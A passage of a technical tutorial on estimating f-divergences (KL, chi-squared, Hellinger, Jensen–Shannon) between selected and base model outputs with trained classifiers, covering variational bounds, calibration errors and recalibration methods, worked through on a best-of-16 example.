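Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, worked out the ingredients for a long list of divergences. These are five of them:

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | $f^*(s)$ | Optimal critic | Output activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ | $t\ln t$ | $e^{s-1}$ | $1+\ln r$ | $v$ |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ | $-\ln t$ | $-1-\ln(-s)$, for $s<0$ | $-1/r$ | $-e^{-v}$ |
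| Twice Jensen–Shannon | $t\ln t-(t+1)\ln\frac{t+1}{2}$ | $-\ln(2-e^s)$, for $s<\ln 2$ | $\ln\frac{2r}{1+r}$ | $\ln 2-\ln(1+e^{-v})$ |
| Squared Hellinger | $(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | $s/(1-s)$, for $s<1$ | $1-1/\sqrt r$ | $1-e^{-v}$ |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | $s^2/4+s$ | $2(r-1)$ | $v$ |

A neural network's final layer can produce any real number $v$, but some conjugates are finite only for certain slopes, so the last column gives an activation that maps $v$ to an allowed slope. For example, the curve $-\ln t$ always slopes downwards, so a critic for $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ has to be negative, which the activation $-e^{-v}$ guarantees. All five activations increase with $v$, so a larger $v$ always means that the output looks more like a selected one. The threshold is $T = f'(1)$, where the estimated ratio is 1.

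The original table contains two errors. Its Jensen–Shannon generator gives twice the divergence printed beside it, and its chi-squared integral divides by $p$, although the generator $(t-1)^2$ requires dividing by $q$.

### f-GAN and its critic half

Nowozin and colleagues wanted to train a generator. In their setting $p$ is the distribution of real images and $q_\theta$ is the distribution of images from a network with parameters $\theta$. The critic is a second network with parameters $\omega$, and both work on one objective:

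$$\min_\theta\max_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[T_\omega(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[f^*(T_\omega(x))]$$

Adjusting $\omega$ raises the bound towards the true divergence, while adjusting $\theta$ lowers the bound, which moves the generator towards the data. Each iteration of their algorithm takes one gradient step on both at the same time.

They tested this on a case with a known answer, fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians. The KL divergence of the best possible Gaussian was 0.2831, and the trained objective ended at 0.2801. The objective ended below the optimal divergence for all five divergences they tried, as expected of a lower bound. The fitted Gaussian also depended on the choice of divergence. Its mean was 1.03 with $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ and 1.56 with $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, because no single Gaussian matches the mixture and each divergence penalises the mismatch differently.

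To measure selection, an analyst only needs to maximise over $\omega$. Both distributions are fixed, so there is no generator to train, and training the critic is ordinary supervised learning with a single loss.

Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, use the bound this way to evaluate finished image and microbiome generators. They compare the real data with an equal mixture of real and generated data, which keeps the ratio between 0 and 2 even where the generator produces nothing. This relative ratio is $2r/(1+r)$, twice the output of an optimal balanced classifier. On handwritten digits, they found that even generators with good fidelity and coverage over-produced certain regions of the data. They also prove that replacing each output by its true density ratio preserves every f-divergence, so a critic that returns one number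 per output can be enough.

### What the cross-entropy loss already measures

An analyst who has trained a classifier has also estimated a divergence, without any extra step. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average of two KL divergences, from $p$ and from $q$ to their equal mixture:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)$$

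With balanced classes the optimal classifier is $D^* = p/(p+q)$, so the ratio of $p$ to the mixture is $2D^*$ and the ratio of $q$ to it is $2(1-D^*)$. Substituting these gives

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \ln 2 + \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_p[\ln D^*] + \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_q[\ln(1-D^*)] = \ln 2 - L(D^*)$$

where $L$ is the average cross-entropy. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, used this identity to show what their generator minimises when the discriminator is optimal. A classifier that predicts 0.5 everywhere has loss $\ln 2 = 0.693$, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the improvement over guessing. It measures how much one output reveals, on average, about which set it came from. With unequal classes, the analyst subtracts the loss from the entropy of the labels instead of from $\ln 2$ and gets a weighted version.

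No classifier has a lower expected loss than $D^*$, so $\ln 2 - L(D)$ is a lower bound on the divergence for any $D$. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that in adversarial training, a generator paired with a poor discriminator is minimising a loose lower bound, so its updates may not move it in the right direction. The bound is convenient for measurement, since a poor classifier understates the divergence.

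In the running best-of-16 example, the optimal loss is 0.273, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.420 nats. The badly shaped cross-entropy fit, $5.7u^7$, has a loss of about 0.31, which gives an estimate of 0.38 nats.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, so it barely changes once a classifier separates the two sets well. No formula converts it into KL divergence, so an analyst who wants KL has to estimate it from the density ratios.

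### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

KL has a second variational bound, named after Donsker and Varadhan:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \ge \mathbb{E}_p[T(x)] - \ln\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{T(x)}\big]$$

The proof needs no conjugates. Reweight the base by $e^{T}$ and divide by the total so that probabilities sum to 1, which gives a new distribution $q_T(x) = q(x)e^{T(x)}/\mathbb{E}_q[e^T]$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) - \mathrm{KL}(p\|q_T) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\ln\frac{q_T(x)}{q(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_p[T] - \ln\mathbb{E}_q[e^T]$$

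and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q_T)$ can't be negative. Equality holds when $q_T = p$, so the optimal critic is $\ln r$ plus any constant.

With $T=\ln\hat r$ and $Z$ as the mean of $\hat r$ over the base, the Donsker–Varadhan bound on the KL divergence subtracts $\ln Z$ from the plug-in estimate, while the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan (NWJ) bound subtracts $Z-1$. Both are lower bounds, and $\ln Z \le Z-1$, so the Donsker–Varadhan bound is at least as close to the true divergence for any given $\hat r$.

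The difference arises because the tangent-line argument doesn't use the fact that a true ratio averages 1. *Tighter Variational Representations of f-Divergences via Restriction to Probability Measures* (2012) proves that using this fact gives a bound at least as tight for any class of critics. One way to use it, from *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020), is to add a constant to the critic, chosen to make the bound as tight as possible. For KL, this turns the NWJ bound into the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

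*Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation* (2020) treats this as one case of a general procedure for tightening such bounds. Applied to chi-squared, with the critic free to change by a scale factor as well as a constant, the idea gives something an analyst can use with no classifier at all. For any measurable property $g(x)$ of an output,

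$$\chi^2(p\|q) \ge \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_p[g]-\mathbb{E}_q[g]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_q(g)}$$

In best-of-16, winners have a mean rank of 0.941, and base outputs have a mean rank of 0.5 with variance 1/12. The two means and the variance imply that the chi-squared divergence is at least 2.34, and its true value is 7.26.

### Three readings of one classifier

Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's logit after the class-size correction, so that $\hat r = e^{h}$. The same trained model then gives three estimates of KL:

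- plug-in: $\mathbb{E}_p[h]$
- NWJ: $1+\mathbb{E}_p[h]-\mathbb{E}_q[e^h]$
- Donsker–Varadhan: $\mathbb{E}_p[h]-\ln\mathbb{E}_q[e^h]$

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference between the first two. Earlier work put the classifier's ratio directly into the divergence, which gives an approximation that isn't guaranteed to be a bound. Adding 1 to the logit and using the result as the NWJ critic gives a lower bound from the same network. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) likewise first estimates the ratio by logistic regression, and either bound can then turn that ratio into an estimate.

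The four estimated ratios below all come from earlier mistakes or successes with best-of-16. The averages are exact, so sampling noise plays no part.

| Estimated ratio | Mean over base | Plug-in | NWJ | Donsker–Varadhan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16u^{15}$ (correct) | 1 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| $5.7u^7$ (cross-entropy fit) | 0.72 | 1.31 | 1.59 | 1.64 |
| $10.4u^7$ (least-squares fit) | 1.30 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
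| $u^{15}$ (class sizes not corrected) | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0.00 | 1.84 |

The least-squares curve has the wrong shape, but its plug-in estimate of 1.91 is above the true value of 1.84, and an analyst would have no reason to suspect it. Both bounds stay below 1.84. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is 1.64 for both $u^7$ curves because it does not depend on the scale of the ratio. For the same reason, it gives the right answer when the analyst forgets to account for the class sizes. Dividing the ratios by their mean over the base before computing the plug-in estimate has exactly the same effect.

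Poole and colleagues found that training directly on the NWJ bound is unstable because of the exponential in its second term. They report that the classifier loss gives log-ratios with less variance and about the same accuracy. *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds* (2021) also trains with a Jensen–Shannon objective, and suggests putting the learned log-ratio into an average or another bound if the value itself matters.

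Poole and colleagues' numbers are a little less favourable than their summary. They estimated mutual information, which is the KL divergence between pairs of variables as they occur together and the same variables paired at random. On 20-dimensional Gaussian data with a true value of 2 nats, classifier training followed by the NWJ reading gave 1.2, and direct NWJ training gave 1.6. At 10 nats the two methods gave nearly the same estimates, 8.1 and 8.0. When they supplied the known conditional density, the critic had much less to learn and the NWJ reading matched the true value at every level from 2 to 10 nats, so the shortfall came mostly from the learned critic.

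### Which readings stay lower bounds on held-out samples

In practice, sample means replace the exact averages. The NWJ formula is a sum of averages, and the expected value of a sample mean is the true mean. So if the critic was fixed before the samples were drawn, the expected NWJ estimate equals the exact bound and can't exceed the true divergence. The same argument applies to $\ln 2$ minus the held-out cross-entropy.

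The guarantee applies to the expected value, so any single estimate can still be too high. With the correct ratio for best-of-16 and samples of 1,000 winners and 1,000 base outputs, the NWJ estimate has a standard error of 0.09 nats, so a value of 1.95 would not be unusual. The plug-in estimate has a standard error of only 0.03 nats because it doesn't average the ratios themselves, which becomes exponentially noisier as KL grows.

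The estimate should be computed on samples that weren't used to train the critic. A flexible enough network can memorise its training samples, giving huge values to the selected outputs and very negative ones to the base outputs, which makes the estimate grow without limit. Nguyen and colleagues did fit and evaluate on the same samples, but they restricted the class of functions or penalised complexity. Even so, if the class contains the true ratio, the maximum over the class is at least the value at the true ratio, which equals the KL divergence on average, so any bias is upward. They prove that the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ when the ratio is smooth to an order above half the number of dimensions, which is a demanding assumption for text.

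Donsker–Varadhan loses its guarantee even on held-out samples. The problem is the logarithm of a sample mean. Let $\hat Z$ be the mean of $e^{h}$ over the held-out base outputs. Its expectation is $Z$, but the logarithm is concave, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln\hat Z] \le \ln\mathbb{E}[\hat Z] = \ln Z$$

Low values of $\hat Z$ lower its logarithm by more than equally high values raise it. Because the formula subtracts this logarithm, sampling error in $\hat Z$ biases the estimate upward. Poole and colleagues conclude that the sampled version is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because an imperfect critic lowers the estimate, the logarithm raises it, and either effect can be larger.

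With the correct ratio for best-of-16, the upward bias is about 0.004 nats for 1,000 base outputs and 0.04 for 100. With a single base output, $\ln\hat Z$ is the log-ratio of that output, and the expected estimate is 14.06 nats. Larger batches that are still far too small for the divergence also give estimates that are too high, but by less.

There is a simple repair. For any positive number $a$, $\ln Z \le Z/a + \ln a - 1$, and so

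$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}_p\big[\ln(\hat r/a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\hat r/a\big]$$

This is NWJ with the ratio divided by $a$, and Poole and colleagues recommend it over the sampled Donsker–Varadhan estimate. The analyst can set $a$ to the mean ratio on half of the held-out base outputs, then evaluate the formula on the other half. Because $a$ doesn't depend on the second half, the result is a lower bound in expectation. If $a$ is off by 8.5%, the typical error from 1,000 base outputs in this example, the bound drops by only about 0.004 nats.

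This split version seems the best default for claiming that selection moved the distribution by at least some amount. The plug-in estimate is still worth reporting next to it, because a value well above the bound is a warning that the ratios average more than 1.

### Which divergence answers which question

The classifier's ratios can go into any of these formulas, and the answers for a single selection procedure are very different. Mroueh gives closed forms for best-of-n. Like the KL formula, they all become upper bounds when scores tie. (The Jensen–Shannon value comes from the optimal loss above.)

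| Divergence | Best-of-n | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ | $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ | 1.84 nats |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ | $n-1-\ln n$ | 12.23 nats |
| Chi-squared | $\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$ | 7.26 |
| Squared Hellinger | $\frac{2(\sqrt n-1)^2}{n+1}$ | 1.06 (maximum 2) |
| Jensen–Shannon | – | 0.42 nats (maximum 0.69) |

$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ measures how much more common selection has made the outputs that users now see. Here it is 1.84, and exponentiating gives 6.3, the geometric mean of the ratio over winners. Use the KL to describe how hard someone has optimised, since studies of over-optimisation report it.

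Chi-squared is the ordinary mean of the ratio over winners, here $256/31 = 8.26$, minus 1. That mean determines how well old base outputs can stand in for selected ones. If the analyst reweights 1,000 base outputs by their ratios, the weighted sample is about as informative as $1000/8.26 \approx 121$ real winners. Chi-squared also limits side effects. Rearranging the inequality for a property $g$ shows that best-of-16 can't move the mean of any property by more than $\sqrt{7.26} = 2.7$ of its standard deviations under the base.

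Squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon treat $p$ and $q$ symmetrically and have a maximum. They are useful for measuring how easily an observer could tell the two sets apart, and they make stable scores for ranking many systems. They are poor measures of how extreme a large shift is.

$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ averages over base outputs, so it reflects what selection has removed and might suit someone worried about lost variety. It grows almost in proportion to $n$. Doubling $n$ to 32 raises it to 27.5 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ only goes from 1.84 to 2.50. If selection removes some outputs completely, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is infinite, a case that *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) includes in the definition.

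Comparing best-of-16 with a filter that accepts only the top 16% of base outputs requires more than one divergence. The filter has about the same $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ as best-of-16 and a smaller chi-squared, 5.3 against 7.26, but its $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is infinite.

Mroueh calls $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ the forward KL, but Nowozin and colleagues call it the reverse KL, so it is safer to write out the arguments than to use either name.

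For small shifts, the choice of f-divergence hardly matters. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) notes that every f-divergence is approximately proportional to chi-squared when the ratios are close to 1. For example, if a developer applies best-of-2 to a random tenth of requests, all ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The KL divergence is then about 0.0017 nats in either direction, half the chi-squared value of 0.0033.

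For large shifts, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is also by far the hardest of the five to estimate. The estimate is just the average of $-\ln\hat r$ over base outputs. For best-of-16 selection, base outputs with a rank below 0.65 account for 12.15 of the 12.23 nats, but a set of 1,000 winners contains, on average, only one output ranked that low. Nearly the whole estimate therefore depends on how the classifier extrapolates into a region where it has seen almost no selected outputs.

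## How miscalibrated probabilities distort the estimate

All the estimates so far treat the classifier's output as a probability, which is right only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that for every $s$, a fraction $s$ of the samples given probability $s$ came from $p$. For example, nine in ten of the samples with a score of 0.9 should be selected outputs. An *overconfident* classifier gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1, and an *underconfident* one gives probabilities too close to the middle.

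A classifier can rank every output correctly and still be badly miscalibrated. The estimated divergence is then wrong, sometimes by a lot.

### An error in the logit is an error in the log-ratio

Suppose the logit, with balanced classes, is off by some amount $\varepsilon(x)$, so that $\ln\hat r = \ln r + \varepsilon$. The plug-in estimate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ln\hat r] = \mathrm{KL}(p\|q) + \mathbb{E}_p[\varepsilon]$$

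Collecting more winners to average over doesn't shrink the second term, because the error belongs to the classifier.

The NWJ bound responds differently. Its last term is $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r] = \mathbb{E}_q[r e^{\varepsilon}] = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{\varepsilon}]$, so the bound equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) - \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\varepsilon} - 1 - \varepsilon\big]$$

The subtracted quantity is never negative. It is about half the mean squared error when errors in the log-ratio are small, but large positive errors increase it more than negative ones of the same size. It is 0.72 nats for an error of +1 and 0.37 nats for an error of −1.

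Multiplying every log-ratio from the correct best-of-16 classifier by 1.5 makes the classifier overconfident, and multiplying by 0.5 makes it underconfident. The ranking of outputs stays the same in both cases. Accuracy also stays the same, because each logit keeps its sign and every output therefore remains on the same side of $D = 0.5$. The averages below are exact.

| Log-ratios multiplied by | Mean ratio over base | Plug-in | NWJ | Donsker–Varadhan | Cross-entropy |
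|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 0.295 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0.273 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 1.67 | 0.315 |

The plug-in estimate scales with the log-ratios, so overconfidence raises it by half and underconfidence halves it. The two bounds stay below the true value in both cases. Overconfidence distorts NWJ more because NWJ averages the ratios themselves, and overconfidence raises the ratio at the top rank from 16 to 64.

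The Donsker–Varadhan bound is much more stable because it depends only on the shape of the ratio. Dividing the overconfident ratio by its mean gives $23.5u^{22.5}$, which is the ratio for best-of-23.5. Doing the same to the underconfident ratio gives the ratio for best-of-8.5. The bound falls short by the KL divergence from best-of-16 to each of these, which is 0.08 nats for the overconfident ratio and 0.16 nats for the underconfident one.

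A classifier with a low validation loss can still give an inaccurate plug-in estimate. Overconfidence adds only 0.02 nats to the loss, as the cross-entropy column shows, but raises the plug-in estimate by 0.92.

A *calibration plot* can also make the problem look small. The plot groups held-out samples by predicted probability and compares each group's prediction with its fraction of selected outputs. At the top rank, the overconfident classifier predicts 98.5% where the true fraction is 94.1%. This gap of four percentage points makes the estimated ratio four times too large. Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities makes such errors visible.

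### Why classifiers become overconfident

Once the classifier separates the selected outputs from the base outputs in a finite training set, minimizing cross-entropy pushes it toward overconfidence. If every selected output has a positive logit and every base output a negative one, each doubling of the logits lowers the loss on every sample. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the logits can keep growing for as long as training continues.

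Suppose an analyst represents each output by 4,096 numbers taken from a neural network and fits logistic regression to 1,000 winners and 1,000 base outputs. There are more dimensions than outputs, so some linear function will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if both came from the same distribution.

Leonte, Huser and Veraart (2025), in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*, describe the same process in neural networks. When the loss levels off, networks often keep raising their confidence on samples they already classify correctly. To counter this, they simulate new training data at every step, so the network has nothing to memorise. An analyst could do the same if the base model and the selection take little compute to run, but not with a fixed log of outputs.

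Overconfidence can have causes other than overfitting. Leonte and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression is overconfident even when its model is correct and it has far more samples than parameters. This overconfidence shrinks as the amount of data grows.

Sparse data at the extremes makes these errors worse. With 1,000 best-of-16 winners and 1,000 base outputs, the region above the 99.9th percentile contains about 16 winners and one base output on average. In 37% of such data sets it contains no base output, so the data don't keep a flexible classifier's logit near its correct value of about 2.8. The further apart the two distributions are, the fewer samples fall in the overlap, where the data can constrain the ratio.

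### Low loss with a poor correction

Theorems from image generation show how a classifier with a low loss can fail. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps, each following an estimated gradient of the log-density. *Discriminator guidance* trains a classifier to separate real images from generated ones and adds the gradient of its logit to each step. If the logit were exactly $\ln r$, this would correct the model's error.

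Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models*, prove that the classifier's cross-entropy can be arbitrarily low while the KL divergence from the real images to the refined distribution is arbitrarily high. Their construction adds a small, rapid ripple to the optimal logit. The height of the ripple determines the loss, while its frequency determines the error in the gradient. (If the distributions overlap, no classifier can bring the loss below a positive minimum, so the theorem only makes sense for a loss close to that minimum.)

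The ripple might seem contrived, but their second theorem shows that ordinary overfitting is enough. It covers one-dimensional distributions with smooth densities and a classifier whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ on each of $N$ training samples per class. The expected squared error of the gradient then grows in proportion to

$$N\,(1-\mathrm{TV})^4\,\ln^2\epsilon$$

When a real sample and a generated one lie close together, the overfitted classifier gives them logits of about $+\ln(1/\epsilon)$ and $-\ln(1/\epsilon)$, so the logit has to change steeply between them. The refined model's KL divergence includes the squared error in this slope, accumulated over all the denoising steps, so enough overfitting makes the refined model worse than the original. The factor $(1-\mathrm{TV})^4$ makes the damage greatest when the distributions overlap heavily, as they usually do when the original model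 is already good.

Both theorems concern the gradient of the logit, but a divergence estimate uses only the logit's value, so the rippling classifier would give a nearly correct KL. But overfitting does ruin an estimate computed on the training samples. If the classifier's loss is at most 0.001 on each training sample, the plug-in estimate is at least 6.9 nats, whatever the true divergence is.

### Evidence from simulation-based inference

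Much of the evidence on miscalibrated ratios comes from simulation-based inference, where a scientist has a simulator that turns parameters $\theta$ into data $x$ but can't compute the probability of the data. *Neural ratio estimation* trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from randomly shuffled ones. Multiplying the resulting ratio by the prior gives a posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. If the classifier is overconfident, the posterior tends to be too narrow.

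The usual test measures *coverage*. The scientist draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, computes the smallest region that holds 95% of the estimated posterior, and records whether the true parameters fall inside. Over many repetitions, they should fall inside 95% of the time.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran this test on seven simulators, including a toy problem and models of a queue, epidemics, particle collisions and gravitational waves. They compared ratio estimation with methods that model the posterior or the likelihood directly, and with older methods that keep only the simulations resembling the observed data. Every method could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging the ratios from several classifiers increased coverage on average, so they recommend such ensembles as a simple way to reduce overconfidence.

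Perfect coverage or calibration doesn't make an estimate informative. A method that ignores the data and returns the prior has perfect coverage, just as a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on balanced classes. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the information gained.

A classifier can be overconfident even when it is trained on a lot of data. In *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation*, Jarugula, Nord and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on nearly two million simulated images of galaxies that bend the light of other galaxies behind them. They still added a calibration step, fitted on another 5,000 simulated lenses, to counter overconfidence. Their method multiplies the ratios from many lenses to estimate properties of dark energy and matter, so any error the lenses share accumulates. They write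 that no density estimator or later calibration step yet guarantees a calibrated posterior on real data.

In *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods*, Picchini (2026) also treats overconfidence as well documented and proposes checking calibration over a region somewhat wider than the reported posterior.

A classifier can also be underconfident. Leonte and colleagues found this when they trained a standard ratio classifier on simulated time series of 1,500 points. Its nominal and actual coverage differed by 12.9 percentage points on average.

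These studies measure coverage rather than KL, and none of them involve text, so we can't infer from them how large the error would be for a language model. But they do give reason to doubt that a neural classifier's raw probabilities are good enough.

### Training for caution

Some methods try to prevent overconfidence during training. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) argues that scientists should prefer too much uncertainty to too little, because overconfidence can lead them to reject a true theory. Underconfidence is similarly preferable for an analyst who wants to claim that selection moved a distribution by at least some amount, because it usually lowers the plug-in estimate.

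His thesis develops *balancing*, which penalises a classifier for violating a condition that the optimal one satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_q[D(x)] = 1$$

For $D^* = p/(p+q)$, the averages under $p$ and $q$ add up to $\sum_x p(x) = 1$. Checking this sum is a weak test on its own. In the best-of-16 example, it is 1.06 for the overconfident classifier and 0.89 for the underconfident one, so the test detects underconfidence, which is harmless, more readily than overconfidence. In experiments, balanced classifiers were often close to calibrated or underconfident.

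Delaunoy also uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the network's weights. These need no such penalty and can work with few training samples.

### Repairing the probabilities afterwards

The alternative is to keep the classifier unchanged and fit a function that maps its scores to better-calibrated probabilities. Fitting this function requires samples that the classifier didn't train on, and the final estimate requires a third set that neither step has used.

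*Temperature scaling*, the simplest correction, divides every logit by one number, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on the calibration samples. In the best-of-16 example, the overconfident classifier's logits are all 1.5 times their correct values, so dividing by 1.5 corrects them exactly. A classifier that is well calibrated on most outputs and overconfident only at its highest probabilities would need a more flexible correction.

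*Beta calibration*, which Leonte and colleagues use, has three parameters. It replaces a probability $s$ with one whose logit is

$$c + a\ln s - b\ln(1-s)$$

Setting $a = b$ gives temperature scaling plus a constant. When $a$ and $b$ differ, $a$ mostly controls the correction for outputs that look like base ones, and $b$ the correction for those that look selected.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It fits the best non-decreasing step function to the labels, and each step's height is the fraction of selected outputs among the samples on that step. In a particle-physics study, *A Guide to Constraining Effective Field Theories with Machine Learning* (2018), Brehmer, Cranmer and colleagues found that histograms, kernel density estimates and logistic regression did no better than isotonic regression.

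Isotonic regression can fit probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends, which is a problem for estimating KL. In a balanced best-of-16 sample, the highest-ranked output is a winner 94% of the time. When it is, the top step contains only winners, so its fitted probability is 1 and the ratio is infinite. The analyst has to merge the end steps with their neighbours or cap the probabilities.

### The ratio of score densities

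Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2016), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, estimate the score's density among selected outputs, $p_S(s)$, and among base outputs, $q_S(s)$, and divide one by the other instead of treating the score as a probability. Because the score is a single number, a histogram can be enough to estimate each density.

Dividing the score's density under $p$ by its density under $q$ provably recovers the exact ratio whenever the score is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of $r(x)$. All outputs with the same score then share the same ratio $r$, so $p(x) = r\,q(x)$ for each of them, and summing over them gives $p_S(s) = r\,q_S(s)$. The classifier only has to rank outputs by their ratio, because the ratio's values come from the score densities. Both of the distorted best-of-16 classifiers meet this condition, so the method fully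 corrects their ratio estimates if the density estimates are good.

A histogram slightly underestimates the KL divergence because it merges nearby scores. With ten bins that each hold a tenth of the base outputs, the top bin holds 81% of the winners. Its ratio is therefore 8.1, although the true ratios in it run from 3.3 to 16. The ten bins give a KL of 1.73 nats instead of 1.84. Finer bins reduce the error but contain fewer samples.

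Tree-based classifiers can violate the ordering condition because their scores change in jumps. Cranmer and colleagues expect these classifiers to do less well on small training sets and recommend models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks.

Brehmer and colleagues call this *probability calibration*. They call rescaling the ratios to average 1 over the base *expectation calibration*. It would bring the two distorted classifiers' estimates only to 1.75 and 1.67 nats. They also warn that a few outputs with very large, badly estimated ratios can dominate the mean, and dividing by it then distorts the ratios of all the other outputs.

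They also suggest weighting the base outputs by their estimated ratios and training a second classifier to separate them from the selected outputs. This test doesn't require anyone to choose a property to compare. If the second classifier succeeds, the ratios are wrong, but if it fails, either the ratios are good or the classifier is poor.

### A calibrated classifier cannot overstate the divergence

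The score densities also reveal what calibration achieves when the classifier's ordering is wrong. If a fraction $\pi$ of the pooled samples come from $p$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sample with score $s$ is a selected output:

$$\frac{\pi\,p_S(s)}{\pi\,p_S(s) + (1-\pi)\,q_S(s)}$$

For a calibrated classifier this probability is $s$ itself. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

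$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p_S(s)}{q_S(s)}$$

The left side is the classifier's estimated ratio, with the class-size correction. A calibrated classifier therefore gives the exact density ratio of its own score. Averaging the logarithm over selected outputs gives the plug-in estimate, and since the score is a function of the output, the data-processing inequality applies:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ln\hat r] = \mathrm{KL}(p_S\|q_S) \le \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$$

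Calibration removes overstatement and leaves understatement. The classifier that always outputs 0.5 estimates a divergence of zero. One that records only whether a best-of-16 output is in the top tenth, and reports the correct probability for each case, estimates 1.42 nats. No correction of the score alone can restore the information that the score has lost. (A stricter condition, *multicalibration*, requires calibration within many subgroups of outputs as well.)

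For a calibrated classifier, the ratios also average 1 over the base, so the plug-in, NWJ and Donsker–Varadhan estimates all agree. A clear gap between them on a large sample is a sign of miscalibration. However, they can also agree when the ratio is not calibrated. For best-of-16, the uncalibrated ratio $8u^7$ gives 1.64 nats on all three.

The inequality requires exact calibration, which is impossible to achieve with a finite sample. An estimate corrected using a few hundred samples may still overstate the divergence. Recalibrating and then reporting the NWJ value on fresh samples is safer, because that value is a lower bound in expectation even if the correction is poor.

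### When recalibration makes things worse

Leonte and colleagues report that recalibration usually fails for standard ratio estimation in their field. They attribute this to the distance between the two distributions. When a classifier can separate nearly all the samples, its outputs cluster near 0 and 1, leaving few intermediate values to guide the correction.

They applied their classifier to time series of 1,000 points, shorter than those it had trained on. Its cross-entropy was 0.039, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Before recalibration, its coverage was off by 1.8 percentage points on average. Beta calibration increased this error to 12.4 points, even though it slightly improved the cross-entropy.

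The good initial coverage was partly luck, because two errors happened to cancel. The classifier was underconfident at its training length and became more confident than it should have on shorter series. At the other two lengths tested, 1,500 and 2,000 points, recalibration did improve coverage.

Splitting the comparison into four easier ones, each with its own classifier, worked better. Recalibrating those classifiers separately reduced the combined coverage error at 1,000 points from 11.9 percentage points to 1.5. Their mean log-ratios added up to 6.18 nats, whereas the single classifier gave 5.46 before recalibration and 5.23 after. If the four classifiers are close to calibrated, their total shouldn't overstate the divergence, so the single classifier's estimate was probably too low before recalibration and further from the true value after it.

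An analyst can guard against this by computing the NWJ bound with and without the correction on samples set aside for choosing between the two versions. The analyst then keeps the version with the higher bound and recomputes its bound on fresh samples to get the final value.

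## Bounds from accuracy and the ROC curve

Recalibration tries to correct the classifier's probabilities. An analyst can also discard the probabilities and keep only the classifier's ranking of outputs. Results that depend only on this ranking are the same for the overconfident, underconfident and correct best-of-16 classifiers.

### Accuracy and total variation

Cut the ranking at some score and label every output above the cut "selected". Let $A$ be the set of outputs above the cut. With equal numbers of selected and base outputs, the accuracy of this rule is

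$$\tfrac12 p(A) + \tfrac12\big(1-q(A)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[p(A)-q(A)\big]$$

The difference in brackets can't exceed TV, so

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 2\times\text{accuracy} - 1$$

The two sides are equal when $A$ contains exactly the outputs with a ratio above 1. In best-of-16, these are the outputs above rank 0.831, which make up 94.8% of winners and 16.9% of base outputs. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.890, and TV is 0.779.

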